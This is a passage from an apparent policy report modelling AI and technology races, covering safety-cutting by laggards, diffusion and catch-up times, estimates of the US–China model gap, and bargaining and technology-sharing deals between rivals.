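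The long shot keeps the laggard's chance of winning from falling below 5 percent. The chance is the same at a gap of 15 discoveries as at a gap of seven, but a leader that relied on the ordinary curve would think a rival 15 discoveries behind had almost no chance.

### Cutting safety to catch up

A player can also gain time by skipping tests and safeguards. This is a gamble too, but a failure may harm both sides. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask whether the danger is greater when the laggard is behind or when it has caught up.

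Each player in the model has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level at the end of each period. In every period, each player either waits or deploys a version of the technology. A version at the limit of a player's knowledge is dangerous, while a simpler one, a level below that limit, is safer. A player that reaches level three can win without any risk. If there is a disaster, both sides lose 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the other side loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them.

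In one example, each attempt at the limit of a player's knowledge has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and each attempt one level below that limit has a 1 percent chance. If an attempt with the simplest version ends the race 14 percent of the time, through either victory or disaster, a laggard at level one has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster per attempt. At level two, it can deploy something equally capable with a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster.

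Whether the laggard gambles depends on how bad losing would be. If it expects to lose anyway, winning gains it e, while a disaster costs it only a further 1 − e. The value of one attempt is therefore roughly:

0.03 × e − 0.11 × (1 − e)

This comes to +0.016 when enmity is 0.9, so the laggard gambles. At 0.5 it is −0.04, so the laggard waits until it knows more.

The effect on the shared risk is large in the first case. With enmity at 0.9 and the players' chance of moving up a level set at 1 percent per period, as in the same example, the race ends in disaster about 41 percent of the time if one player is at level two and the other at level one, but only about 7 percent of the time if both are at level two. With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 7 percent in both positions and very slightly higher when both players are at level two.

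Stafford and colleagues prove a more general version of this pattern, under certain conditions on the other parameters. The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the simplest version ends the race. If this product is high, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. If it is lower, a tie is more dangerous, and if it is lower still, nobody takes any risk. A laggard with no workable technology adds little danger, however hostile it is. A laggard is dangerous when it has something it could deploy but would probably lose if it waited.

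Making the technology a little safer can raise the total danger in this model. In an example with enmity at 0.3, a laggard will always deploy its best version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent, but may hold back if the risk is higher. The danger rises when an improvement moves the risk from just above that threshold to just below it, because a laggard that was holding back will then deploy.

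In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, rivals cut safety drastically when they discover that they are nearly equal, and compete less when they discover that they are far apart. The results probably differ because the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* also learns to use the technology more safely as it catches up. If knowledge makes a technology more powerful without making it safer, a narrowing gap is more worrying.

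*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment that looked for this kind of risk-taking in people. Participants were paired online, and the analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from then on. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but could lose all earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

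Players chose the unsafe option 58 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their preregistered hypotheses about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it. The result about falling behind comes from a later exploratory analysis.

That result is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.34, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option themselves, the effect reversed, and those who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices. The rival's behaviour predicted unsafe choices better than the gap did. Among players who had just chosen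 safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one.

The rules also gave laggards a reason other than desperation to take risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe development without expecting a setback. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a disaster hurts both players no matter who wins.

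*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports on language models playing the same game and a version for three to five players. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent. When the prompt gave GPT-5-nano a risk-seeking character, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a selection effect, because unsafe choices move a player faster and so tend to put the most reckless players in the lead. The same problem affects any attempt to infer the effect of position from the human data, since nobody assigned the players their places in the race.

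## How knowledge flowing from the leader helps the laggard catch up

A laggard can gain ground without discovering anything itself, by reading the leader's publications, hiring its staff, imitating its products or stealing its files. The laggard's reliance on this diffusion affects how long the leader could safely stop.

### The catch-up time after a halt

Gan gives the laggard two sources of progress. Its own research adds capability at speed a, and diffusion closes a share d of the remaining gap each month. When the gap is G, the laggard's total speed is:

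a + dG

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. From then on the gap shrinks at the laggard's speed. Own research removes the same amount every month, while diffusion removes the same fraction of whatever is left. After t months the gap is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d

The laggard draws level when this reaches zero. Solving for t gives the catch-up time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

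catch-up time = ln(1 + dG₀/a) / d

If the laggard was keeping pace before the halt, both sides were moving at a + dG₀, so the lead was G₀/(a + dG₀) months. A laggard that held that speed after the halt would close the gap in exactly that time. It can't, because diffusion fades as the gap closes. Writing u for dG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, Gan shows that:

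catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is close to 1 when there is almost no diffusion, and it rises without limit as the laggard depends more on the leader.

In Gan's main case, the laggard starts six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up, so the ratio is 2 and u must be about 3.9. This means that diffusion supplied 80 percent of the laggard's progress when the leader stopped. If capability is measured in months of the leader's earlier progress, the gap starts at 6 and the laggard's speed at 1, so a is 0.20 and d is 0.133.

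| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Laggard's speed | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The laggard covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

The 80 percent is an estimate based on two other estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calculated how much diffusion would reconcile them. The result is sensitive to these inputs. With the same twelve-month catch-up time, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the laggard's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent. Gan's full model, in which computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, puts the share at 81 percent and d at 10.6 percent a month. Gan describes the calibration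 as illustrative.

Against the same six-month lead, a laggard catches up sooner if it relies less on diffusion. In the full model, a laggard that gets 41 percent of its progress from diffusion, instead of 81 percent, catches up in 7.6 months. One that keeps pace entirely through its own research takes 6.0 months. If it also has as much computing power as the leader, it takes only 4.4 months, because both sides have more computing power than the leader had when it made the same progress.

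This model gives the time a laggard needs to catch up, whereas the earlier curves gave its probability of catching up. Nothing in the model is random, so in the main case a leader that halts for eleven months certainly stays ahead and one that halts for thirteen certainly doesn't. Getting a probability from the model requires adding uncertainty, for instance about how long the halt will last. If the leader had a 5 percent chance of restarting each month, a laggard that needed twelve months would catch up before the restart 54 percent of the time, and one that needed six months would do so 74 percent of the time.

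### When a slow leader is overtaken

A leader might slow down instead of stopping. If it moves at speed s, it adds s to the gap each month while the laggard removes a + dG. The gap therefore drifts towards the level at which the two balance:

resting gap = (s − a) / d

If s is at least as large as a, the resting gap is zero or more and the laggard never overtakes the leader. If s is smaller than a, the laggard eventually overtakes, unless the leader finishes the race first. Diffusion doesn't affect this condition because it stops when the two sides are level, so copying can help the laggard draw level but not move ahead.

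In the worked example, the leader could slow to about a fifth of its former speed and stay ahead for good. In the full model, it could slow even further. The leader starts with half of its computing power on capability research, and Gan calculates that 0.86 percent of the total would be enough to keep the lead. The laggard moves at 13 percent of the leader's original pace. Because research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the leader can match that pace with less than 2 percent of the computing power it was using for research. With only 0.5 percent of its total on research, it would lose the lead after about 20 months.

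But a leader can stay ahead and still lose much of its lead. If the leader in the worked example halves its speed, the gap settles at 2.2 months of progress, and the time it could later stop before the laggard caught up falls from 12 months to 6.8. With the smallest research share that keeps it ahead, the leader has almost none of that time left by the end.

The overtaking condition also affects how a laggard should value the race. A laggard that relies mostly on diffusion can stay a few months behind for years and still have a poor chance of finishing first, since its speed depends on the leader's. A laggard equally far behind that makes its own discoveries has a much better chance, so its no-deal payoff is higher and it has reason to ask for more in a deal.

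### Cutting the laggard's research or cutting diffusion

A leader that wants more time can try to slow the laggard's own research, for example by denying it chips, or reduce diffusion through secrecy and security. Gan finds that, for small cuts, reducing the laggard's research speed by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the lead to the catch-up time, while reducing diffusion by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead.

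With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10 percent cut in either diffusion or research adds about 0.6 months. Cutting diffusion would do twice as much as cutting research if the lead were four months, and half as much if the lead were eight.

Gan also tries larger cuts in the full model. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the laggard's research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. These results can't be used to rank the policies, because the cuts differ in kind and size and Gan leaves out what each would cost.

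All these figures assume that the leader halts as soon as the cut takes effect, before the gap has changed. If the leader carries on at full speed, halving diffusion delays the laggard more than halving its research speed does. By the resting-gap formula, halving diffusion in the worked example eventually doubles the gap from 6 months of progress to 12, and doubles the catch-up time to 24 months. Halving the laggard's research speed widens the gap only to 6.8 months and lengthens the catch-up time to about 17 months, because a laggard that falls further behind has more to copy, which makes up for much of the research it has lost. Secrecy works slowly, however, because the gap takes about ten months to get halfway to its new level after diffusion is halved.

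### How far Chinese AI developers are behind

Several organisations measure the gap between the leading American and Chinese AI models, mostly as a lag in time. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and finds how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 and the first Chinese model to surpass it.

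In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of AI models. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task is a logistic function of the model's capability minus the task's difficulty, the same curve that models of technology races use to convert a capability gap into odds. It then finds the capabilities that best fit the results. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks and 35 models and concluded that the Chinese model, tested in April, was about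 eight months behind. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model, from June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, from December, a lag of six months.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimates somewhat shorter lags. According to NDTV, it judged both of these Chinese models comparable to closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the newsletter Interconnects suggested a lag of three to five months.

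Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to use because it doesn't show how many months of work separate the two sides. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the performance gap at 2.7 percent. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June. That can hardly be a record low if the gap was 2.7 percent in the spring, so the two estimates must measure different things. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of about 3 percent, which it also called a record low.

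### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but CAISI found it was eight months behind on a set that included non-public tests. A developer can tune a model towards a public test, or the model's training data may contain the answers. Easy tests also hide differences, because every good model scores near the maximum. The percentages below come from CAISI's July assessment, which compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

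| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

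There is almost no gap on the first two tests, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview score almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench.

Kimi K3's results were similarly split. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 outscored Opus 4.8 on 30 but Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. At cyber tasks, the British and American institutes placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A laggard can be level in one field and well behind in another, and what matters for a race is its position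 in the field that leads to the decisive technology.

Converting scores into time is another source of disagreement. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponded to eight points on its index. But Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take seven months. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. When the leader releases a much better model, the gap in points opens at once, while the lag in months starts at zero that day and grows. The frontier may also have been rising faster than the trend in 2026.

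All of these comparisons use release dates, but developers don't release models as soon as they finish them. The forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a lag of less than two months. But one commenter puts the true gap at about six months, arguing that Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only weeks before releasing it. The commenter is guessing about Moonshot's timing, and Chinese developers may hold models back too. Still, release dates understate the gap when the leader waits longer than the laggard to release a finished model, and the leader can use that model in its own research in the meantime.

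The measured lags of roughly four to eight months happen to match the range of leads that Gan considers. They don't confirm the twelve-month catch-up time, which no one has been able to observe because the American developers have never stopped. They also don't show how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from diffusion. In Gan's model, that share can determine whether the catch-up time is shorter than the lag or twice as long.

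### Copied outputs and chip controls

The most discussed form of diffusion in AI is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story from November, reports that Chinese developers are using distillation more widely and that this could undercut American controls on chip sales. Gan's formula also implies that diffusion could undercut such controls. In the worked example, halving the laggard's own research widens the gap by less than a month of progress as long as diffusion continues.

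It is unclear how much distillation has shortened the lag. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and argues that Kimi K3's weakness at cyber tasks fits the accusation. This is plausible, because public American models refuse many cyber requests and a model distilled from them can learn only from the answers they give. But GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than it did overall. CAISI found its cyber capabilities similar to those of a model from February 2026, four months earlier, while its overall capabilities were six months behind. Weakness in one field is therefore little evidence for or against distillation.

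Both channels narrowed in late 2026, when American rules restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) links the two measures to delays at Z.ai and DeepSeek, including a delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. Because the measures came at the same time, it is unclear from the delays which had the larger effect.

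The Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to leave 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Slower releases lengthen the measured lag even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as the last one did. A developer's newest model averages three months old when releases are six months apart, and six months old when they are 12 months apart. If Moonshot were the only Chinese developer near the frontier, this change alone would add three months to the lag as Epoch AI measures it, day by day. Releases from other Chinese developers in between would reduce the effect, unless the same restrictions slowed them too.

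## What each side will accept at a given gap

A six-month lag matters in a negotiation because it indicates how likely the laggard is to win. If the leader can offer any share of the prize and both sides can rely on the promise, the laggard's chance of winning affects only the terms of the deal. But it can rule out a deal if the leader has only one fixed package to offer, or if the deal itself would change who is likely to win.

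### Dividing the prize

Suppose the prize is worth 1, the laggard would win a race with probability q, and racing costs each side c. The laggard's no-deal payoff is then q − c and the leader's is 1 − q − c, so the leader will give up at most q + c. Any share between these limits is better for both sides than racing:

q − c < laggard's share < q + c

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If racing costs each side 0.05, a laggard with a 35 percent chance of winning should get between 0.30 and 0.40 of the prize, and one with a 12 percent chance should get between 0.07 and 0.17. The range is 0.10 wide in both cases because its width depends only on the cost of racing. A laggard with less than a 5 percent chance would stay out of the race even if it got nothing in return, as in Fearon's $100 example.

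Fearon assumes the two sides either don't mind risk or dislike it. If they dislike it, more deals become possible, and the gap starts to affect how much there is to gain from a deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps one. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as valuable as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the race, although the race yields about 5,000 on average.

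Extending the calculation to uneven odds gives the following limits for a division of the 10,000 units:

| Laggard's chance of winning | Least the laggard will accept | Most the leader will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 25% | 10 | 9,000 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 6,019 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 880 |

There are always deals both powers would accept, but the range is widest at even odds. Both would accept an equal split only if the laggard's chance is at least about 8 percent. Forethought concludes that rivals have most to gain from a deal before either pulls ahead. How much they would lose by waiting depends on how strongly they dislike risk, which the example represents with a formula chosen for convenience rather than based on measurement.

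### Why rivals may race anyway

Rivals may still race if they disagree about the odds. Suppose the laggard puts its chance at 35 percent and the leader puts it at 20 percent. With c at 0.05, the laggard demands at least 0.30 and the leader offers at most 0.25. No deal is possible when the laggard's estimate of its chance exceeds the leader's estimate of it by more than 2c, which is 10 percentage points here.

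The laggard could try to settle the disagreement by revealing what it knows, but it may have good reasons not to. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria partly because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan knew much more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack would have helped Russia counter it. A laggard with a secret breakthrough has the same problem, since proving the breakthrough might mean giving it away.

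A prize that can't be divided seems to be another obstacle to a deal. A decisive technology may be such a prize, because two rivals can't both dominate each other. Fearon accepts that indivisible prizes could in principle cause wars but doubts that they often do, because states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisibility is never the real obstacle, because the rivals could draw lots for the whole prize, with odds that match their chances in the race. Each would have the same chance of winning as in the race, without the cost of racing.

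But whoever lost the lottery could still race. A laggard with a 24 percent chance of winning would gain 0.19 on average by going back on the agreement, after subtracting the 0.05 that racing would use up. So the lottery fails because neither side can bind itself to the result. Powell therefore reduces Fearon's three explanations to two: private information and the inability to make binding promises.

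### A single package

States rarely bargain over exact shares. Fearon notes that European princes once bought and sold territory freely, while nationalism has made such trades much harder for modern leaders. A leader in a technology race might have only one politically feasible offer, such as access to certain civilian technologies. Let this package be worth b to the laggard and cost the leader k. Each side compares it with racing:

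- The laggard accepts if b is at least q − c, which means that q is at most b + c.
- The leader makes the offer if k is at most q + c, which means that q is at least k − c.

A deal is therefore possible only if the laggard's chance of winning is between k − c and b + c. For example, if b is 0.25, k is 0.20 and c is 0.05, the laggard's chance must be between 15 and 30 percent.

Only gaps of two and three meet this condition on the curve for an unknown finish an average of ten discoveries away. A laggard one discovery behind has a 35 percent chance and would rather race than take the package. At a gap of four, its chance is 12 percent, and the leader would rather race than offer the package. The laggard still gains by racing at gaps of up to six, so at gaps of four to six the two sides race, even though the laggard would accept the package if the leader offered it.

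In a longer race, both sides would accept the same package at wider gaps. If an average of 50 discoveries remain, the laggard's chance of catching up is between 15 and 30 percent at gaps of three to six discoveries. A laggard two discoveries behind would accept the deal in the shorter race but refuse it in the longer one.

Changing the package widens, moves or removes the band. The last column below again uses the shorter race and keeps c at 0.05.

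| Value to laggard (b) | Cost to leader (k) | Laggard's chance must be | Gaps at which both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 15–30% | 2, 3 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 15–35% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 10–30% | 2, 3, 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 25–30% | None |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | No value works | None |

Making the package more valuable to the laggard helps when the gap is small, and lowering its cost to the leader helps when the gap is large. The band is b − k + 2c wide, so it vanishes if the package's cost to the leader exceeds its benefit to the laggard by more than 2c. In the fourth row there is still a band, but the laggard's chance falls from above it (35 percent at a gap of one) to below it (24 percent at a gap of two). A higher cost of racing extends the band at both ends. If c doubles to 0.10 in the original example, the deal works at every gap from one to four.

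These results depend on the package being fixed. If the two sides could also exchange money, the original package would work at any gap where the laggard was willing to race. At a gap of one, the leader would also pay the laggard between 0.05 and 0.20. At a gap of four, the laggard would pay the leader between 0.04 and 0.18.

The example also assumes that the package's value and the leader's loss from providing it are the same at every gap. A leader that is far ahead may lose less by sharing knowledge it has already moved beyond. If it lost only 0.16 by providing the package at a gap of four, it would make the offer at that gap too.

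### When the deal changes the odds

A deal can also fail because it would change the positions that made it acceptable. Suppose a laggard two discoveries behind could expect 0.19 from racing immediately, but agrees to stop its research in return for the leader's promise of a share of the prize later. The leader then makes two more discoveries, which widens the gap to four. The laggard's chance has now fallen to 12 percent, so if it threatened to resume the race, the leader would concede at most 0.165 to prevent it.

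Both sides would have done better with a promise of 0.24 than by racing, but once the laggard stopped, it would lose the threat that earned it the offer, and the leader would have no reason to keep the promise. The laggard can foresee this, so it should race from the start. If the leader were going to gain only one discovery, the laggard would still have a 17 percent chance and the leader would concede up to 0.22, so the deal could survive.

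Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power is about to grow by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the value the two sides save by not fighting. In this example, the surplus is 2c, or 0.10. The laggard's chance falls by 0.125 if the gap grows from two to four, which is more than the surplus, but by only 0.074 if the gap grows to three. An immediate payment can make up the difference, but a leader whose wealth depends on winning the race may have little to pay with before it wins.

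Powell derives the condition from models of war in which fighting destroys a fraction d of what the states are fighting over. If the states are patient, the declining one attacks when its rival's chance of victory is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a tenth of the value, the threshold is 11 percentage points. The declining state fights because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peace once its rival was stronger. As Fearon points out, it need not expect its rival to attack.

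Fearon uses the Winter War of 1939 as an example of a concession that would have changed the balance of power. Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns cared little about the islands but refused to give them up, partly because they expected Stalin to use his improved position to demand more. The two sides then fought a damaging war that both would have preferred to avoid.

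The size of each concession matters as well as the total. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which territory also provides military strength, so each concession weakens the side that makes it. If each concession shifts the odds only slightly, the weaker side gives way a little at a time and the two sides never fight. But they may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the odds sharply. For a technology race, this suggests compensating the laggard in stages as it winds down its programme. A laggard that had to dismantle everything at once would have no threat left before it knew whether the leader would compensate it.

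A deal that narrows the gap creates the opposite problem. Suppose the leader shares a discovery that helps with the decisive technology with a laggard that is two discoveries behind. The laggard's chance rises from 24 to 35 percent. It could then race and expect about 0.297, slightly more than the 0.290 that the leader was willing to concede to avoid a race, so the leader would do better to refuse the deal. The leader can reduce this danger by sharing knowledge that is of little use for the decisive technology, and by spreading the sharing over many rounds so that the laggard always has something to lose.

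The leader may even benefit from limiting its own growth. Fearon compares this to compensation in classical European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory would let its rivals gain too, so that they had less reason to attack it. Forethought suggests that two powers could agree to grow in proportion, each ready to retaliate if the other moved ahead. This works only if they can observe each other's growth, they value future cooperation, and no single violation would be decisive. The last condition is the hardest to meet when one more discovery might end the race.

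### Promises about what happens after the race

The problem is worst when the leader promises to treat the laggard well after winning. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public pledge is convincing only if the United States would lose more than it gained by breaking it. But a decisive technology increases the gain and may reduce the loss. A financial penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and a defeated rival would have little power to punish a broken promise.

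Patell and Guest add that intentions can change too. Different people may be in charge by the time the technology arrives, or power may change what the same people want. They call this the type shift problem, and the earlier difficulty the power shift problem. One possible answer is a foreclosure guarantee, their term for an action that makes it difficult or impossible for the winner to threaten its rivals' survival, whatever it later wants.

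The promise doesn't have to be perfect, however. An adversary may doubt that the technology would be decisive, that the United States would get it first, or that the United States would use it aggressively. Patell and Guest argue that, given this uncertainty, modest reassurance could stop the adversary from launching a preventive attack. An adversary that expected to catch up later might also need reassurance only for a while.

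Fearon is among those who doubt that AGI would be decisive. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that a country that lost the race but had nuclear weapons could still destroy some of the winner's cities, and so could resist coercion over its most vital interests. If he is right, the stakes are lower than many race models assume, and the loser's nuclear threat would give the winner some reason to honour a deal.

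### When firms share unfinished research

Firms can bargain without most of these difficulties, because courts enforce their contracts. Erkal and Minehart (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, study when a leading firm will share an intermediate result. In their model, two firms must each complete two equally difficult steps before they can sell a product. The first to finish earns a monopoly profit until the other finishes, after which each earns a smaller duopoly profit. At any point, the leader can license one step to the laggard for a fee. The fee can be any size, so the firms share whenever doing so raises their joint profit.

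Suppose the leader has finished and the laggard has one step to go. Sharing lets the laggard enter the market at once, which ends the monopoly but saves the laggard's remaining research costs. The firms share if:

2 × duopoly profit > monopoly profit − laggard's research cost

Say a monopolist earns 4 a year, each duopolist earns 1, and research costs a firm 0.5 a year. Sharing would then reduce the firms' joint income from 3.5 a year to 2, so they don't share.

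Now suppose the leader has completed one step and the laggard none. The gap is still one step, but the laggard might yet finish first. If it does, sharing will have brought the first sales forward, which is worth 4.5 a year in monopoly profit and saved research. If the leader finishes first, sharing shortens its monopoly and costs the firms 1.5 a year, as before. Erkal and Minehart weight these two outcomes by how likely they are and how soon they would come. If each firm completes a step every two years on average and discounts the future at 20 percent a year, the weights are 0.34 and 0.66:

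0.34 × 4.5 − 0.66 × 1.5 = 0.54

The result is positive, so the firms share the first step but not the second. With these costs and duopoly profits, they would share both steps if the monopoly profit were below 2.5, and neither if it were above 5.7. Erkal and Minehart prove that if the laggard never quits, firms that share at a given gap late in the project will also share at that gap earlier. They extend the proof to projects with three steps. The incentive to share therefore weakens as the end approaches, even if the gap stays the same.

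A wider gap also weakens the incentive to share. In the three-step version, the firms may share when the leader has completed two steps and the laggard one, but not when the laggard has completed none, because the leader then has a longer monopoly to protect. In an earlier version of the paper, Erkal and Minehart (2007) also find that the incentive grows as the gap shrinks. The fixed package, by contrast, fails at small gaps as well as large ones. Licensing can work at small gaps because a laggard who buys a licence stays in the race, so it doesn't need compensation for giving up a good chance of winning, and because the fee can adjust to what the knowledge is worth to the laggard.

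These patterns can change if the laggard might quit. When duopoly profits are low, a laggard that falls two steps behind may drop out and leave the leader with a permanent monopoly. This gives the leader a reason to withhold its first result, hoping to get two steps ahead. If the laggard completes the first step anyway and then falls one behind again, the leader can no longer drive it out, so it may agree to share late in the project after refusing to share early.

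The prospect that the laggard will quit can also encourage sharing. If the laggard will quit as soon as the leader finishes, the two firms will never compete in the market. Erkal and Minehart find that the firms then always share the first step, because two firms working on the second will finish it sooner than one. This case is the closest to a race for a decisive technology, but the result probably doesn't apply to hostile states. The firms care only about money, so a licence fee can compensate the leader for the risk that the laggard will win, but no fee would compensate a state for being at its rival's mercy.

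Raising the laggard's research costs has a similarly mixed effect. If stronger patents force the laggard to work around the leader's inventions, it will pay more for a licence, and the firms become more likely to share. But if the extra cost is high enough to drive the laggard out, the leader may prefer to refuse a licence and wait.

Some evidence suggests that firms share less as they approach the market. Erkal and Minehart (2014), in *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D*, mention General Motors and Toyota, which worked together on fuel cells for more than six years and stopped in 2006 because they could no longer agree on terms for sharing intellectual property. They also cite a 1998 study by Lerner and Merges, which found that most biotechnology alliances began at the earliest stages of research. Neither example isolates the effect of approaching competition.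 Small biotechnology firms, for instance, may form alliances early because they need the money.

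## The technology-sharing pact

Under the pact that Stafford and Trager propose, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader keeps sharing older discoveries for as long as the laggard stays out of the race. Unlike a licence between firms, the pact doesn't need a court to enforce it. Stafford and Trager compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons.

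### The rules of the race

In every period, each player decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Discoveries arrive as in the overtaking curve for an unknown finish line, where v is the chance of a discovery and t is the chance that a frontier discovery is decisive. At the end of the period, both players see what happened, and whoever is ahead may then share as much of its lead as it likes.

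Apart from the cost of research, four things determine the players' payoffs:

- Every discovery brings a benefit in each later period. If both players have the discovery, each gets half of the benefit. If only the leader has it, the leader gets all of it.
- The player that reaches the decisive technology first receives a prize in every period from then on.
- The other player suffers a loss in every period from then on.
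- Research sometimes causes an accident, which hurts both players equally no matter who caused it. Knowledge that the leader passes on is safe, because the leader has already tried it out.

In Stafford and Trager's main example, v and t are again 0.4 and 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The benefit of a discovery is 0.9 per period, the prize is 1 and the loss is 4. Accidents from each player's research do an average of 0.25 of damage per period to that player and the same to its rival.

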